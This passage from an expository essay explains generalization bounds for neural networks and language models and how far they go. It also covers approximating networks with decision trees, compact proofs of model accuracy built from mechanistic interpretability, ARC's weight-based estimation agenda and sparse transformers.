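If the lender trains the network's weights on her own records, she has to count the weights in its description. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments has about 1.6 million. At 32 bits each, they fill 6.6 megabytes, which gives a margin of about 1,900 percentage points with 50,000 training photographs. A margin below 100 points would require a file smaller than 18 kilobytes, which is less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

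The weighted bound is also subject to the failure of uniform convergence described earlier, because networks that carry detailed traces of their training samples have no short descriptions. Theorists therefore usually compress the network or make it random first.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to random models. Someone fixes a distribution P over models before seeing the data, uses the data to choose another distribution Q, and draws a model from Q for each prediction. In a version that Akinwande and colleagues take from a 1999 paper by David McAllester, the average true error exceeds the average sample error by at most

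√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. Suppose Q is P restricted to a set of good models with a total probability of 1 in 1,000 under P. The divergence is then ln 1,000, however small the probability of each model, and with 10,000 records the margin is 3.2 points. Using a set of models helps with networks because small changes to the weights often make little difference. Akinwande and colleagues credit Dziugaite and Roy with using PAC-Bayes in 2017 to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. Such a bound covers the random mixture of networks, but not necessarily the single network that training produced.

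Language models have more training data per weight, but the first bounds for them still required extreme compression. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues compressed GPT-2, an early language model, and showed that the compressed model's most likely next token is wrong at most 96.17% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model could no longer write coherent text, and one sample begins "th he the startedt at its".

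The 96.17% limit comes from counting each stretch of 1,024 tokens as one example. Lotfi and colleagues obtained similar limits by counting each whole document as one. Language models have far more weights than training documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts each token as an example. This requires much less compression, and the compressed GPT-2 with the best bound produced visibly more coherent text.

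Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the token-level method and applied it to the Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Its unit is the nat. They rounded each weight to 4 bits and mixed a small amount of random guessing into the predictions, so that no single loss could be extremely large. If C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V is the number of possible tokens, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about

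C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies.

Finzi and colleagues put this gap at roughly 1.8 nats for 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, which is about the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of computing. A training loss of about 2 nats then guarantees an expected loss of at most 3.8. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 14% and 2% for the right token, compared with 0.002% for guessing among 50,000 tokens. The bounds improved as the models grew, although the comparison left out the 12-billion-weight model because rounding its weights degraded it too much.

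A newer method avoids storing the weights at all. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a network, the student, by recording how to repeat its training:

1. The student generates numbered batches of text with a random-number generator whose starting point is known.
2. A second network, the teacher, which has trained on real data, selects one of these batches. The selection rule makes the chosen text follow the teacher's distribution.
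3. The code records the number of the selected batch, and the student trains on that batch.
4. The process repeats until training ends.

Anyone with the list of numbers can rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data. When the student and teacher agree, encoding a selection takes very few bits. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the whole description is about 1 bit per weight, which would reduce the gap in the formula above to about 0.7 nats.

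The resulting bounds for models with up to billions of weights are tighter than those from an ideal 4-bit compression with no loss of accuracy, and they improve as the models get larger. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code without writing it out, because finding the right batches for a large model would take far too long. The method also requires access to the training process, so a buyer who has only the finished weights cannot use it.

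The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, just as Finzi and colleagues' guarantee covers only the rounded and smoothed model. The token-level bounds are also limited to how well the model would predict if the next token were redrawn in each context from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds do not establish how well the model performs on whole new sequences or how good its generated text is.

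### How much of the puzzle these bounds remove

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. A learner can choose from an enormous class of models and still generalize, as long as it is biased toward some of them over others. For example, he fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that is heavier for coefficients on higher powers of x. The result is a sensible curve when the data are simple, but the same polynomial can also pass through every point of pure noise.

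Unlike VC dimension, description length also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Specifying 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so almost certainly no network with a much shorter description reproduces them all. At that length the margin is 107 percentage points, so the bound is correctly vacuous for a network that has memorised random labels, but it can still be useful for one that has learned from true labels.

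The evidence for ordinary networks is weaker than this argument suggests. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of weights. Akinwande and colleagues list it as using part of the data to choose the prior distribution. Without that step, the bound is 58.2%. They also cite an argument that such data-dependent bounds work much like a test on held-out data.

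Wilson is right that the weighted bound applies to any stored network, because the network's file has a finite length. He therefore rejects the claim that these bounds cover only compressed or random models. But without compression the bound can be useless, as it is for the small Inception network, and the best bounds for language models still cover altered versions of the models or students trained to imitate them.

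He also argues that the choice of description language hardly matters, because a program that translates between two languages takes only kilobytes, while modern datasets can fill terabytes. But it matters a great deal for the lender, because with 10,000 records, even a 1,000-byte description gives a margin of 53 points.

The bounds don't explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger tendency towards them, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show low complexity but don't explain it. The bounds require only a code fixed in advance, and such a code can give short names to networks that people can't read, as in the earlier example of choosing among 1,024 of them.

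### Replacing the network with a tree

A readable model can also replace the network. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* asks when a shallow decision tree can do this. Take a class of simple yes/no questions with a finite VC dimension, such as all halfspaces, and let each branching of the tree ask one of them. For any function c, such as the predictions of a network, exactly one of the following is true:

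- For some distribution and some tolerance, no finite tree is accurate enough.
- An accurate enough tree always exists, but no formula based on the tolerance alone limits its depth for every distribution, even if the formula has to hold only for small tolerances.
- A single depth is enough for every distribution and every tolerance.

Suppose c outputs 1 for points inside a disc and 0 for points outside it. Trees that test only the horizontal coordinate cannot approximate c, because they can't separate two points one above the other. Trees that test arbitrary halfspaces can approximate it, but they may need more and more tests as the points crowd closer to the circle. If a gap around the disc contains no points, a polygon's boundary fits inside the gap, and a tree of fixed depth can test which side of each edge a point is on.

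The proof has two cases, depending on whether decision trees of some fixed depth can do slightly better than guessing on every distribution. If they can, a theorem from game theory gives a random mixture of these trees that is right about each input with probability above 1/2. Uniform convergence shows that a majority vote of a fixed number of trees can replace this mixture, and stacking those trees produces one tree of fixed depth. If no fixed depth is enough, then for any proposed formula for the depth, a mixture of increasingly hard distributions requires deeper trees than the formula allows.

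A tree of fixed depth can still be far too large to read. With the lender's 20 yes/no answers, the third case always holds, because a tree can check all 20 answers. If the network computes whether the number of yeses is even, that tree has more than a million leaves. The theorem also concerns only whether a tree exists, not how much data or computing it takes to find one.

Once the lender has a tree, she has to check that it agrees with the network. She can do this by running both on borrowers' answers, without knowing any outcomes. If they agree on all 10,000 records in a sample not used to build the tree, she can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 0.03% of the distribution. If they disagree on 3% of borrowers and the network errs on 8%, the tree errs on between 5% and 11%.

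High average agreement is not enough if she keeps using the network and treats the tree as an explanation of it. In the pneumonia example, if 5% of patients have asthma, a tree that ignores asthma could match the network on 95% of patients and still miss the network's dangerous error. If she makes decisions with the tree instead, she can measure the tree's errors directly, and its agreement with the network no longer matters.

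### Using understanding as a proof

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights the steps it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such an explanation into proofs of accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

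Each network has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and that the head copies the numbers it gives weight to. The largest number therefore dominates the answer.

Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem guarantees that the calculation's result never exceeds the true accuracy of any network of this design, so running the calculation on a particular network gives a lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, which differ in how much of the explanation they use. This table shows some of the average results.

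| Strategy | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also treat parts of the calculation separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the adjustment for averages | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Simplify the attention pattern further | 31.6% | 2 million |

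The second strategy works because attention takes averages. If the network answers correctly when the largest number appears with the last number and any one other value from the input, it also answers correctly on the full input. The proof therefore takes about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

Shorter proofs analyze each part of the network separately and assume the worst case for each. But one part's worst case may require the largest number to be 10 while another's requires it to be 50. When one part depends mainly on a shared number, the proof can move that part's average into the other calculation, which removes much of the conflict. This doubles the proved accuracy and adds almost no computation. Proofs that simplified the attention pattern were tighter for networks that matched the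 simplified pattern more closely, which suggests that a proof's tightness can also be used to measure how good an explanation is.

If the only goal is to estimate accuracy, sampling is better. Ten thousand random inputs would give a margin of 1.4 points. A proof removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but a proved accuracy of 95.31% still leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the network could be wrong. A proof also requires a known distribution. Gross and colleagues have one because they count all inputs equally, but the lender doesn't have one.

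The main obstacle to shorter proofs was that small errors accumulate. The attention pattern is the product of four matrices. Simplifying the product introduces little error, but simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst way makes the bound vacuous. If 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of at most 1, a worst-case proof must allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent and average zero, the total is typically no more than about 10. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that rely on such assumptions.

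### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is developing estimates of this kind. One of its researchers, speaking only for himself, described its aims in 2026. Under ARC's proposed Matching Sampling Principle, for any network design and level of precision, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights.

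The researcher illustrates the difference from sampling by asking how many whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Someone who tests 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do would estimate 52%. ARC's method could instead start from the assumptions that half of them do and that the answer for one number gives no information about any other. The same 1,000 tests would then move its estimate from 50% by only about two millionths of a percentage point. If the assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and ARC hopes that a further argument can then correct it.

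ARC has such a method for multilayer perceptrons, networks made of plain successive layers. For a known Gaussian distribution of inputs, it calculates the mean, spread and finer properties of each layer's values from those of the layer before. On average over random weights, this gives the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does.

Trained networks are not random, however, and their structure matters most. ARC wants to record that structure as training creates it, use it to improve the estimates, and then estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. This would address rare errors directly, since a sample might never contain such a case. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that it has spent little time on real input distributions. He would regard continued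 failure to find good examples as a serious warning sign.

### Networks with few connections

Developers can also make a network easier to understand by restricting it before training, as the lender does when she caps the number of leaves. In 2025 OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing which quotation mark closes quoted text in computer code, researchers could isolate a small circuit and follow its steps.

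This restriction also shortens the network's description. Suppose a network uses 100,000 of its 100 million possible connections, with 4 bits for each weight. Specifying which connections it uses takes about 1.1 million bits, and the weights take another 400,000. A network that used every connection would need 400 million bits, about 260 times as many.

But 1.5 million bits is still far too much for a person to read. Researchers instead read the circuit for one task, which is a simplified replacement for the full network, so they have to check that the two agree. OpenAI also found that setting more weights to zero made the models less capable, and that it was hard to build larger ones that stayed readable.

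### The case for and against larger networks

Description-length bounds already work for models with billions of weights, and they have become tighter as the models have grown. But they limit average loss, and they do not require anyone to understand the network.

Methods based on understanding have been slower to scale. Researchers have extended compact proofs to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and to more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes starting from a sparse crosscoder, a second model that represents a network's internal activity as features shared across its layers. Automation may remove this bottleneck, since a language model has already found the proof about testing halfspaces described earlier.

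The accumulating errors may be harder to overcome. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, automated proof writing could produce longer proofs but not compact ones. ARC's approach avoids this problem by assuming that errors are independent unless there is evidence of structure, but someone who plants errors can arrange for them to combine.

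Cryptography also presents an obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, reading them would be no better than testing the network from outside. ARC proposes to solve this by watching the structure form during training, but that doesn't help a buyer who receives only the finished network.
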